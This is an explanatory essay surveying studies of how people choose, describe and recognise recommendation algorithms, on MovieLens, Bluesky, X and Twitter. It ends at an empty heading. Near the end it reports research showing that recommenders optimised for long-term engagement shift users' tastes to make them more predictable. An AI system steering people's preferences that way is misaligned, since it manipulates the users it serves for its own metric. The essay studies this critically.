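The site named its algorithms after characters in role-playing games, so that users could remember them without knowing exactly how they worked.

| Name | Description in the menu | How it predicts what a user will like |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | "non-personalized" | Uses each film's average rating, adjusted for how generously the user rates |
| Warrior | "based on ratings" | Looks at how the user rated similar films, counting films as similar if people tend to rate them alike |
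| Wizard | "based on ratings" | Learns 50 numbers for every film and every user from past ratings, and looks for films whose numbers match the user's |
| Bard | "based on movie group point allocation" | Works like Warrior, but from the groups of films the user says she prefers |

The site started each user on Peasant, Warrior or Wizard at random. Users saw a notice about the menu, and picking another algorithm reloaded their recommendations immediately. About a quarter of users (748) switched at least once, with a median of three changes. The total of 11,423 changes is less informative, because one user made 7,296 of them. Of those who switched, 539 settled on an algorithm other than the one they started with. Wizard was the most common final choice, followed fairly closely by Warrior, with Bard and Peasant well behind.

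Because each person started on a randomly assigned algorithm, this is better evidence than an ordinary popularity count. People who started on Peasant were the most likely to try another algorithm, but among everyone who experimented, the starting algorithm had no detectable effect on the final choice. Aimless clicking could also have removed that effect, but it would have left the four algorithms about equally popular.

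It is harder to say what these people preferred. The word "non-personalized" may have put them off Peasant before they looked at any films, and Ekstrand and colleagues accept that users may have liked the idea of personalization more than the recommendations it produced. The comparison between Wizard and Warrior avoids this problem because the menu described them identically. But each algorithm kept the same name throughout, so part of Wizard's lead could have come from people who preferred its name.

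Users asked in the site's forum how Wizard and Warrior differed, but the researchers withheld the answer for the sake of the experiment. The choices therefore are not considered preferences as Lazar and colleagues define them, because those require adequate information. Users also chose quickly, with the median switcher making the first change within ten minutes and the last within 18 hours, and looking at only one page between changes.

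Most people then left the setting alone. Ekstrand and colleagues take these users' later visits as a sign of some satisfaction, but the 44 percent who switched only in their first session came back for a median of just two more sessions.

### Choices that the records didn't predict

The researchers also tried to predict each person's choice from the site's records, because a predictable choice would give the site no new information. For each of the 2,631 users with enough past ratings, they reconstructed the lists of 24 films that Peasant, Warrior and Wizard would have produced just before the experiment. The three lists were clearly different, together containing about 54 different films on average out of a possible 72.

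The researchers then measured how accurately each algorithm predicted the user's five latest ratings, and how popular and varied its films were. None of these measures predicted a user's final choice of algorithm better than guessing Wizard, the general favorite. The age of the user's account, the number of films they had rated and the variety among those films didn't predict it better either.

Perhaps users knew something about their tastes that the records didn't contain, in which case asking them was worthwhile. Or perhaps many saw two decent lists and picked one more or less at random. The site could have helped to separate these explanations by randomly reassigning everyone's algorithm a few months later, because people with a real preference should have returned to the one they chose before.

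In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014) asked people to compare lists from three algorithms and select one to use in future. People's stated satisfaction with the lists predicted which algorithm they selected. They were more satisfied with more diverse lists and less satisfied with more novel ones. This supports the suspicion, raised by Brown's argument, that a company might learn much of what it would learn from a menu of algorithms by using a good questionnaire.

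The two experiments produced different results on novelty. In the first, people judged a single list of ten films and showed no measurable preference between the methods behind Warrior and Wizard. In the second, more people chose Wizard than Warrior, though Wizard recommended the least popular and so probably the least familiar films. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar films put people off at first but become more appealing with experience. That may be right, but most switchers settled within a day, so they had little experience to go on. People may also have chosen Wizard for reasons other than its obscure films.

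In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (2015), Harper and colleagues let MovieLens users adjust how much a film's popularity or age affected its place on their list, rather than pick an algorithm by name. Users rated the adjusted lists more highly than the originals, and their settings varied so much that no single setting would have suited everyone. People may rate a list more highly because they have just helped to make it, so the higher ratings don't prove that the films were better.

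### Why a film site is an easy case

A film recommended on MovieLens is less tempting than a clip that appears as soon as the algorithm selects it, because the user has to find the film and set aside an evening to watch it.

MovieLens users were unusually committed. The median user had held an account for four and a half years and rated 354 films. Of those who switched algorithms, 83.4 percent signed in again at least a week later, compared with 54.5 percent of those who never switched. Active users were probably just more interested in the menu of algorithms, and Ekstrand and colleagues don't conclude that switching made people return. Among people who never switched, the algorithm they were given made no difference to whether they came back.

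The remaining three-quarters of users reveal little about what people want. Many people keep whatever default they are given, and the site did not record who opened the menu, considered the options and decided not to switch.

The options also limited what users could express by choosing. All four algorithms were meant to find films the user would like. A woman who enjoyed action films but wished she preferred documentaries could not express that wish, except perhaps by choosing Peasant, which ignored her tastes. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect second-order preferences, even if every user had them.

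### Thousands of feeds with few takers

Bluesky's custom feeds offer a wider choice on a real social network. Quelle and Bovet (2025), in *Bluesky*, collected the public records of about five million users up to May 2024 and counted 39,639 feeds. Only 139,033 users, or 2.8 percent, had ever "liked" one.

These people had liked about two feeds each. Quelle and Bovet report averages of two likes per feed and nearly 15 feeds per user, but their totals fit only if those labels are swapped. With the labels swapped, the figures imply that about half of the feeds had no likes. Ten feeds received 16 percent of all likes, and the most popular was Bluesky's own personalized feed, now called Discover.

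Zhou and colleagues repeated the count in January 2026, after Bluesky had grown several times over.

| | May 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds in the data | 39,639 | 88,302 |
| Feeds with at least one like | About 20,000 | 49,069 |
| Average likes among those feeds | 14.8 | 26.9 |
| Likes for the most popular feed | 16,132 | 50,757 |

The average is misleading because a few very popular feeds raise it. In 2026, the median feed with any likes had three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

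A feed with no likes may still suit the person who made it. Several creators told Zhou and colleagues that they had built their first feeds purely for themselves, because interesting posts were hard to find in Bluesky's early days. They decided what the algorithm should select, rather than only choosing among existing algorithms. But feed creators are a tiny minority on Bluesky, where 41,955 creators made the 88,302 feeds and there are more than 30 million accounts.

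People who don't choose an algorithm aren't necessarily happy with the default, since some may not know they have a choice. On MovieLens, a notice told every returning user about the menu. On Bluesky, by contrast, seven of the 24 creators interviewed said that the company should do more to help people find feeds. One said that new users have no idea custom feeds exist, and another that the app still recommends the same top feeds as two years ago. Counting likes also misses some people who do choose, because users can privately pin a feed to their home screen without publicly liking it.

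### Why people add a feed

Zhou and colleagues interviewed creators and the developers of feed-building tools, but not people who only read feeds, so their evidence about readers' motives is second-hand. It still suggests that many people add a feed for company. Some creators wanted to reunite a group that had scattered when its members left Twitter, such as fans of one genre of novel. Others wanted to welcome strangers who had mentioned a board game.

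Someone who joins such a feed may care who is there and have no opinion about how it ranks posts. She may also have joined because somebody asked her to. The creator of one fandom feed sent thousands of messages telling people about feeds and helping them set up their accounts. Some recipients may have agreed without much thought, like the imagined gym members who accept any contract.

*Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed with a narrower purpose, which is to show posts about academic papers from accounts the user already follows, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a paper-hosting site or contains at least three keywords typical of research announcements. The feed does not predict engagement. Greenwood and Garg launched it in March 2025 with a post on Bluesky, and it spread by word of mouth to about 1,000 daily users.

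The users Greenwood and Garg quote mostly liked the feed because it found papers they would otherwise have missed. One added that her home feed "had descended into full politics for the last few weeks". Like Ana, she may have just wanted more science, or like Ruth, she may have wanted to keep something else from taking her attention. The quotations come from people pleased enough to post in public, so they can't show why others tried the feed and left.

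### Adding a feed and reading it

About half of Paper Skygest's users barely returned after their first week. Among those who stayed, average use 16 weeks after their first visit was only slightly below its level in the second week.

That contrast is partly a product of the method. Greenwood and Garg grouped people by their total use of the feed, so anyone who left early was bound to end up in a low-use group. They also excluded people who made five visits or fewer, so more than half of those who tried the feed may have given it up. Still, many people made the feed a habit. In an average week, 810 of about 1,600 users had visits recorded on at least five days.

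Some of those visits may have been background requests, because Bluesky sometimes loads a feed the user hasn't opened, and Greenwood and Garg couldn't tell these requests from real visits. Someone who added a feed and then ignored it could therefore look like a regular reader.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to comparing the feeds people add with the feeds they read across Bluesky. They looked for "active consumers", people who had liked a feed and also liked at least one of its latest posts (up to 500). They found none for 78.8 percent of feeds, but that includes feeds nobody had liked, which can't have active consumers by definition. Among feeds with at least one like, the figure is about 62 percent, so most showed no sign of being read by the people who liked them.

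But people often read a feed without leaving any sign that they did. Paper Skygest's users liked fewer than 1 percent of the posts about papers that it showed them, so a person could read such a feed every day and rarely count as active. The measure can also overcount, because someone who likes a post on her home feed counts as active on any custom feed she has liked that includes the post. Bluesky's public records don't show who has pinned or viewed a feed. Since October 2025, the company has privately told feed operators when people interact with posts inside their feeds, which should make better comparisons possible.

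A feed's creator can also change it after people have pinned it, so a pinned feed may no longer be the one its user chose. One creator told Zhou and colleagues about turning a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people had it pinned. Anyone who kept it may have liked the new posts, or may not have looked at them.

### The feed that most people chose

Likes can also understate how much people read a custom feed. In January 2026, no custom feed had more than 50,757 likes. That spring, about 72,000 people a day were loading For You, the most successful custom feed, which recommends posts liked by people with similar tastes. Its creator, who goes by Spacecowboy, gives this figure in *Serving the For You feed* and puts the average at about 22 requests per person per day. Background loading may inflate these numbers too. About a million people like something on Bluesky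 each day, so For You probably reaches several percent of the network's active users.

For You later became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Zhou and colleagues consider it significant that the favorite in such an open system resembles the big platforms' personalized feeds. MovieLens users had also preferred the algorithms that learned from their ratings. So many people, when given the choice, let their past behavior guide what they see. This is evidence against the expectation that people would use algorithm choice to reject engagement-based ranking. But For You learns from likes, which people give on purpose, and its users may feel differently about an algorithm that learns from how long they linger on a post.

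Users of For You don't want everything it shows them. Spacecowboy tested a change to the algorithm for more than a month, and users in what appears to be the comparison group pressed "show less" 169,848 times and "show more" 41,425 times. After choosing For You, then, users still had many preferences to express through feedback. This doesn't mean that they disliked most of the posts, because people are probably quicker to complain than to praise.

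What people engage with can change when they add a feed. Greenwood and Garg studied 796 people who had recently liked both posts about papers and posts about other things, comparing their likes in the week before and the week after they first used Paper Skygest. On average, they liked 0.56 more posts about papers in the second week, and the share of their likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points. The rise in the share suggests that people weren't simply using Bluesky more. But they weren't randomly assigned to the feed, and someone who has just become interested in a new research topic might both add the feed and like more posts about papers.

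Even on a feed that people have chosen, their likes depend on where a post appears. Paper Skygest's users were four times as likely to like a post at the top as one that never rose above fifth place, although the feed sorts posts only by time. Some may have opened the feed just after a friend announced a paper, but it is more likely that most people pay more attention to whatever comes first. If so, a company can't assume that likes reflect only preference just because the user picked the feed.

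### Nobody asked about endorsement

In the MovieLens records, people tried several algorithms and compared them before settling on one, and their choices differed. On Bluesky, thousands of people built a feed, and hundreds kept using a feed for academic papers for months. Many of these choices were evidently deliberate. People in these studies were not asked whether they were glad to have the tastes that their chosen algorithm served, so none of the studies shows a second-order preference.

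Continued use of a feed doesn't show why someone uses it. A person who opens Paper Skygest every weekday may love papers, need them for work or, like Joan, be trying to acquire a taste for them.

Paper Skygest could be a good place to study why people choose a feed, because Greenwood and Garg can randomly assign users different algorithms and insert survey questions among the posts. They could ask people who have just added the feed what they hope it will do for them, and ask again after three months, including those who have left. The woman whose home feed had filled up with politics could then say whether she had lost interest in politics or was trying to avoid it.

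## How well people can describe and recognise the feed they want

Asking people what they hope a new feed will do is useful only if they can put it into words. They also have to notice whether the feed does what they asked for once they start reading it. Choosing an algorithm depends on both abilities, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

Describing a feed matters more now that apps such as Attie will build one from a typed request. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the feed someone wants and the feed they manage to describe the "articulation gap". They attribute it to two well-known tendencies. People think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and they picture everything going well when they make plans. For example, someone imagining a local news feed thinks of the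 stories she would enjoy and forgets to exclude weather alerts for places she has never been.

### What "funny posts" leaves open

Suppose Ana asks for "funny posts", and the options are a pun about cheese, a joke about a senator's gaffe, and a post mocking a stranger's wedding dress. Her description gives no reason to rank one above another, because she hasn't said whether politics is welcome, how harsh a joke may be, or who may be its target. She may have firm views on these points that she didn't think to mention. One participant in the study asked for "very funny videos" with good editing and jokes, then preferred whichever feed had more political satire.

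Popowski and colleagues had a language model interview people to draw out such details, asking one question at a time in three stages. The first stage covers purpose, meaning what a post should do for the user and how she wants to feel. The second covers topics, including related subjects she might want and ones she would rather avoid. The third covers the qualities of a post, such as its tone. For example, one person had to say how sharp the snark should be, from "light/playful only" to "full-on spicy takes".

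After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then writes a specification, which the user can correct. In one case, a two-sentence request for unbiased, well-sourced news became several hundred words of rules. The rules favored short factual updates about the United States and penalized missing links, capital letters and appeals to call one's representatives.

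The system turns a specification into a ranking in two steps. It first removes posts that aren't broadly about a relevant topic. It then rates each remaining post from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the specification and puts the highest-rated posts at the top. When the researchers combined the two steps, posts on excluded topics got high ratings for their other qualities.

If Ana tells the interviewer that she enjoys political jokes and hates seeing private individuals mocked, the ratings might change as follows. The numbers are invented.

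| Post | Rating for "funny posts" | Rating after the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese pun | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Senator's gaffe | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stranger's wedding dress | 0.8 | 0 |

### Does the interview help?

Popowski and colleagues tested the interview on 400 Americans who regularly used Twitter. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed without help. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to either the interview or a second attempt at writing, with instructions to consider purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid. This comparison matters because a second attempt and a checklist might have helped even without the interview. Each person then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds and said which feed they preferred.

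| | After the interview | After written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred their first feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview gave more people a feed they liked better, but it didn't reduce the share who preferred their first attempt. People liked 56 percent of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22 percent, compared with 50 percent and 28 percent in their first feed. Written instructions made little difference, partly because many people barely changed their descriptions, and some couldn't tell their two feeds apart.

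Some people who preferred their first feed found the new one repetitive, and others found it less relevant. One person who wanted *Star Wars* posts got more of them from the first description. When few posts on a subject are available, adding preferences about tone and style to a description can raise the ranking of posts that match those preferences but are about something else.

The researchers tried an earlier version of the interview on 102 people. Participants liked 67 percent of the posts in the interview feed and 60 percent in their first feed, but they split almost evenly, 40 percent to 38, over which feed they preferred. A feed can contain better posts and still be worse as a whole, for instance if the posts are too alike. The researchers then revised the interviewer's instructions to discourage very narrow requests, and added the question about how much each preference mattered.

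The 48 percent may also be a little too high. The two feeds appeared in random order, but Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may have guessed which was which and favored the one they had worked harder on.

### Finding a preference or forming one

An interview could uncover a preference that Ana already had or lead her to form one. When the interviewer asked one participant which place "my community" referred to, the participant said northeast Ohio, and must have known that before being asked. If the interviewer asks Ana whether she prefers gentle teasing or sharp roasts, she may have to decide on the spot.

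Popowski and colleagues think preferences are "often constructed during the interaction". Participants frequently repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. They also answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and the system could then give those answers too much weight.

People who had been through the interview rated the posts in their first feed lower than people in the other group did, which fits both explanations. The interview may have made them realize what they had wanted from the start, or it may have given them a new standard that the old feed couldn't meet. Their liking for the new feed is ambiguous in the same way, since someone who has just decided that she enjoys wordplay will like seeing it in her feed.

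A preference that someone forms during an interview can still be her own. Joan, for example, is deliberately trying to form a preference by reading about science. Reflection often changes what people want, so a reflective preference may well be a new one. It is more worrying if a different list of suggestions would have led Ana to a different preference that she held just as sincerely. Whoever writes the interviewer's instructions would then have considerable influence over what users come to want.

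Researchers could test how much people's answers depend on the suggestions they are given by interviewing the same people twice, a few weeks apart, with different suggestions each time. A company could rely on the parts of a person's feed description that were the same in both interviews. It would do better to treat answers that changed with the suggestions as tentative and see how people reacted to the posts.

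### Two weeks with a feed made to order

In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) let people describe a feed and then use it in their everyday browsing. The user types what she wants, and a language model proposes sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and rules about what to include or limit, all of which she can edit. The system collects recent posts from the sources, uses a model to score each one from 0 to 10 against her rules, and discards the zeros. It ranks the rest by a mix of relevance, recency and popularity that she picks. Popularity is based on likes, replies and reposts, so other people's engagement can still affect her feed, but the system doesn't learn from her own.

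Fifteen Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, built 36 feeds and used them for a median of 11 days. Several found posts they would otherwise have missed. One user had muted 30 keywords but still saw researchers' posts about politics. With a custom feed, that user could read the researchers' posts about their research without the political ones.

Participants also valued being able to like posts freely. On most platforms, a like is both a friendly gesture to the author and an instruction to the algorithm. One participant used to be careful about liking and replying, for fear of spoiling future recommendations, and enjoyed not having to worry about this. If other users are as careful, the engagement data companies collect already contain some deliberate attempts to steer the feed.

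In return, participants gave up a feed that improves without effort from them. One was happy with the filtering but also wanted the system to learn from behavior, and admitted to wanting more control while wanting "to continue to be lazy".

Some participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. One was tired of a certain kind of post in which people mention a tool they have made, but couldn't define it because the posts weren't quite advertisements. Another failed to describe their own sense of humor. A third likened the problem to that of the judge who famously said he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. They might have done better by pointing to examples.

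Another participant could describe what they wanted but was reluctant to. They wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write this down when the people living through the conflict couldn't tune it out. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, this is close to a guilty hatred, because the person dislikes the posts and seems to disapprove of disliking them. Someone like this may leave the request out, just as people sometimes give aspirational answers in surveys. The description would then reflect their second-order preference, and a company that had only the description wouldn't know that this conflicted with the first-order preference shown by the posts they skipped.

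The language model makes mistakes as well. El Malki and colleagues had people check a sample of posts against the users' instructions. The checkers judged 70 percent relevant, 16 percent irrelevant, and 7 percent to be posts the system should have excluded. A user who sees an unwanted post therefore can't easily tell whether she described her feed badly or the model misapplied a good description.

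### Picking out one's own feed

To find out whether people can tell that a feed follows their wishes, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds. They used the same list of 19 values with which Epstein and colleagues compared users and their feeds on X. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it supported each value. Each value also had a weight, w, between −1 and 1, and a post's total was the weighted sum of its scores, s:

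Total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₉s₁₉

Suppose Joan gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.25, reputation −1 and everything else zero. A post about a neighbor's fundraiser scores 5 for caring and 1 for reputation, so its total is 5 − 1 = 4. A post boasting about a promotion scores 6 for achievement and 4 for reputation, so its total is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, and it ranks below the fundraiser post.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then saw pairs of unlabeled feeds, each with 20 posts. One feed was in Twitter's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person held strongly. When asked which feed contained more content reflecting that value, people were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy varied considerably between values. It was about 90 percent for caring and 62 percent for acting independently,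 but only 47 percent for avoiding upsetting others.

The second experiment is closer to algorithm choice, because 250 people set the weights themselves by moving sliders and watching the feed change. Depending on their group, they could adjust between one and five values, or all 19. They were then shown four new sets of posts and had to pick out the feed that followed their settings.

The last column of the table assumes that people either recognized the feed or guessed at random. Under that assumption, an accuracy of 76.1 percent means that they recognized the feed in 52 percent of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

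| Feed to identify | Correct answers | Implied recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by one value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| Self-made, one slider moved | 72.6% | 45% |
| Self-made, several sliders moved | 61.5% | 23% |

People who had just built a feed with several sliders apparently recognized it less than a quarter of the time. Recognition didn't get much worse when they moved more than two or three sliders. The order of posts in people's self-made feeds had almost no correlation with Twitter's order, so similarity between the feeds doesn't explain why people had trouble telling them apart.

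Users aren't necessarily to blame for this. People often disagree about which values a post expresses, so a user may reasonably reject the model's labels. The system also couldn't show a user posts about achievement if Twitter had supplied none. Twitter's ranking may also have matched some of what people asked for. In a small follow-up, people who could move all 19 sliders recognised their feed 69 percent of the time when the alternative was a random shuffle, compared with 61 percent when it was Twitter's order.

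Even so, if Ruth keeps a feed she configured herself, these results give a company less reason to conclude that her settings suit her. If she can hardly distinguish the feed from the default, she might have kept it with quite different settings. She may tell the two feeds apart better after several weeks than after 20 posts, but nobody in the experiment used their feed for that long. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also didn't ask people which feed they preferred, so a person could have identified her own feed correctly and disliked it.

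The settings can also give a false impression of the person who chose them. People's slider positions had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their answers to the questionnaire. The researchers asked 13 other people to think aloud as they used the sliders. One raised the achievement slider to get posts about AI. Another cared about nature but lowered that slider because she expected Twitter users to amplify the worst of any discussion of it. A company that inferred their values from these settings would conclude that the first person was ambitious and the second didn't care about nature.

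### Mistakes that better tools can fix

Good questions can remind people of things they forgot to exclude, and ordinary language helps those who can't find the right keyword. Buttons on individual posts are quicker to use but easier to misinterpret, because someone who dislikes a post might dislike its topic, its author or its tone. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed, and seven saw the system wrongly infer why they had reacted to a post.

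These participants cared most about being able to check what the system had recorded and correct it. Having fewer controls didn't reliably make the task feel easier. Goyal and colleagues also warn that quick reactions create "preference debt", the later work of clearing out rules that no longer match what the user wants. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes an editable log of past instructions, which could make that work easier.

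People also have to remember to make corrections. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave each of 15 people one of two tools for YouTube Shorts, to use in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. With both tools, people could write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. One kept these preferences on a separate page, while the other also showed brief questions during viewing, such as whether a video matched a preference.

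The two groups wrote similar numbers of preferences, but people who got questions while viewing refined theirs an average of 11.5 times each. The seven people in the other group made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the tool existed.

Only 20 percent of the videos in their feeds matched what they had said they wanted, compared with 49 percent in the other group, so their inactivity doesn't mean they were satisfied. Barua and colleagues attribute much of that difference to another feature of the second tool, which watched and liked suitable videos in the background to steer YouTube's algorithm. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the refinements helped.

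The questions also had little effect on the kinds of preferences people expressed. Participants mostly named topics, such as New York restaurants, rather than asking for more variety, a slower pace or help with compulsive viewing. Ruth could spend weeks refining a list of topics and never tell the tool that she wants to be able to stop watching.

Other requests fail however well people word them. The interview system rates each post separately, so it can't limit Ruth to two election posts a day. One Bonsai user asked for people who lived nearby, but the system had no information about where anyone lived. A tool could at least tell users when it can't do what they ask.

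Better descriptions help less with another mistake: approving of a feed at first and then not returning to it. Participants in the interview study judged their feeds within a session of about 40 minutes. The Bonsai study lasted longer, and its results were more mixed. Four of the 15 users kept refining their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile, and five were content after a few edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one.

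One of those six described getting a first working feed as "very quick and empowering". They had tried to recreate their Following feed with Bonsai, but went back to the original after noticing that the posts they engaged with most came from accounts they already followed. If their description of the feed was wrong, an interview might have helped. But the description may have been accurate, and the feed may not have been worth the time it took to maintain. In that case, they could hardly have told an interviewer this beforehand, because they learned it only by using the feed.

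## When the feed has shaped the person who chooses

People often learn what they want from a feed by using it, but using it can also change what they want, whom they follow and what they believe. If a company spends a year showing someone clips of people shouting and then lets her choose a ranking algorithm, her choice partly reflects what she was shown. If the company treats that choice as evidence about her alone, it overlooks the effects of its own earlier ranking.

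Collecting more choices doesn't correct for the default feed's influence on what users choose. Suppose 40 percent of users would pick a calm feed if they had never used the default, but using the default for a year lowers that figure to 30 percent. Some people will press the wrong button or choose in a bad mood, and in a large sample those errors roughly cancel out. The ten-point gap remains because the default pushed people in the same direction. A company that asks a million users instead of a thousand will only become more confident that the answer is 30 percent.

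The MovieLens experiment found no such effect of the starting algorithm, but most people who switched had settled on a choice within a day, so the algorithm they started with had little time to change their taste in films.

### Seven weeks on X

A longer experiment ran on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a "For you" tab, ranked by an algorithm, and a "Following" tab, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 on the chronological one.

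The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turned the algorithm on | Turned the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
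| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, though it didn't detectably change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other side. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations for the policy and current-events questions combined. It seems to have come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats.

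The algorithm had shown people a somewhat larger share of conservative posts than their chronological feeds did (17.1 percent against 14.6) and a far smaller share of posts from news outlets (11.3 percent against 26.7). Yet turning it off didn't move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of whom people follow. Those who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who turned it off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before.

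The evidence that people keep following the same accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed is indirect. The researchers collected 2,387 people's lists of followed accounts only once, after the experiment, so they couldn't see whether anyone kept or dropped a particular account. But people who had left the algorithmic feed followed much the same mix of accounts as people who had stayed. Among those who had left, 10.0 percent followed a conservative account, compared with 9.8 percent of those who had stayed.

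Suppose Ana uses the chronological feed, tries the algorithm for two months and then switches back. Her chronological feed will differ from the old one because it now includes the accounts she followed in the meantime. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on with those of people who had left it off. Conservative accounts supplied 60 percent more of the posts in the first group's feeds, or about 24 posts in every hundred instead of 15. The estimate relies on the minority of participants who ran a browser extension. If the pattern holds for Ana, she will have to go through her list of follows as well as change the setting to undo her two months on the algorithm.

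The same would apply to many of the other feeds she might choose. Bluesky's feed of academic papers, for example, draws only on accounts the user already follows, so whatever led her to follow those accounts also affects what she sees.

The personalized feed may have changed as well by the time someone returns to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign raised engagement even after it ended, apparently because the recommender had learned from the behavior the campaign caused.

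Ana's new follows aren't necessarily mistakes. She liked what she read, and the algorithm may have introduced her to writers she would always have enjoyed. The experiment can't separate that kind of discovery from unwelcome influence. Its published results also don't include which feed participants chose once the payments stopped, so it is still a conjecture that people changed by a feed go on to choose a different algorithm. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to feeds for some months and then letting them pick freely. Any difference between the groups' picks would show how much the earlier feed had influenced the choice.

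There are other reasons for caution. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between turning the algorithm on and turning it off, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control. X has also changed. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*, the company's chatbot, Grok, now ranks the Following tab as well, although users can still get chronological order. Social Media Today reports that this ranking uses predicted engagement. Someone who returns to that tab today may therefore wrongly think she has left engagement-based ranking.

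### Predicting the change before it happens

A company could try to estimate how a new algorithm will change its users before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what people were offered and chose. The model infers each user's current preferences and how they tend to change. The company can then simulate months of use under an algorithm that nobody has tried yet.

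The company also needs a way to tell which changes are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider fairly safe, without trying to define unwanted changes directly. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences she would develop if the system showed her posts at random, which they call a "natural" shift. The company then estimates how much she would have valued the posts she picked under each set of preferences.

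They tested this on simulated users, comparing a system that maximized long-term engagement with one that also gave weight to both reference points.

| How the chosen items score | Engagement only | With both reference points |
|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By her initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By her "natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first system got more engagement by moving users toward tastes that made them easier to predict. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. A third system, which optimized only for immediate engagement, moved users in the same direction but not as far.

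Because Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, it can't show how often real services do this. It does show that the system that has changed its users most can have the best engagement data.

### When January and February disagree

Predicting how a feed will change someone doesn't settle whether the change is good. In an invented example, Ana can have a calm feed or a heated political feed for January and February. At the start, she values a month of the calm feed at 3 and a month of the heated one at −2. After a month on the heated feed, she would value it at 9 a month and the calm one at 1.

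| Feed for both months | Total, judged by Ana in early January | Total, judged by Ana after a heated January | Each month judged at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Heated | −4 | 18 | 7 |

Suppose Ana would pick a calm feed over a heated one if a company offered her both on January 1. If the company instead put her on the heated feed by default and offered the choice on February 1, she would pick the heated one. Both choices can be informed and sincere. Most services make the second kind of offer, since they add a menu of algorithms years after people start using the default.

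Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for someone, and in their model a system's actions can change that function. They argue that recommenders trained to maximize long-term engagement come closest to using the last column, which values each moment as the user sees it at the time. Such a system would choose the heated feed for Ana, because 7 is more than 6. If it planned only one month ahead, it would choose the calm feed, because −2 is less than 3. But planning less far ahead isn't always safer, because clickbait gets clicks immediately, and a system has to plan further ahead to account for users losing trust in it.

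Using only Ana's initial preferences avoids this result, but it can trap people in their current tastes. Suppose the user is instead Joan, who finds science boring but hopes to become interested in it, and the choice is whether to show her a science feed rather than the heated one. The numbers can stay the same, with science worth −2 to her now and 9 after a month. A system that followed her January 1 tastes would never show her any science. Yet most people would probably say that the science feed helped Joan and the heated feed harmed Ana. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a man whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Changing the story while keeping the numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

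They compare eight possible goals for such a system and find a flaw in each. The most cautious goal lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. If Ana and Joan would otherwise have calm feeds, their January selves veto both the heated feed and the science feed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often recommend doing nothing. They prefer to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and to require that she later endorse the outcome. The second condition offers little protection by itself, because Ana's later self happily endorses the heated feed. The limit would have to protect her, and somebody has to decide how strict it should be for a user like Joan.

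### Asking before changing someone

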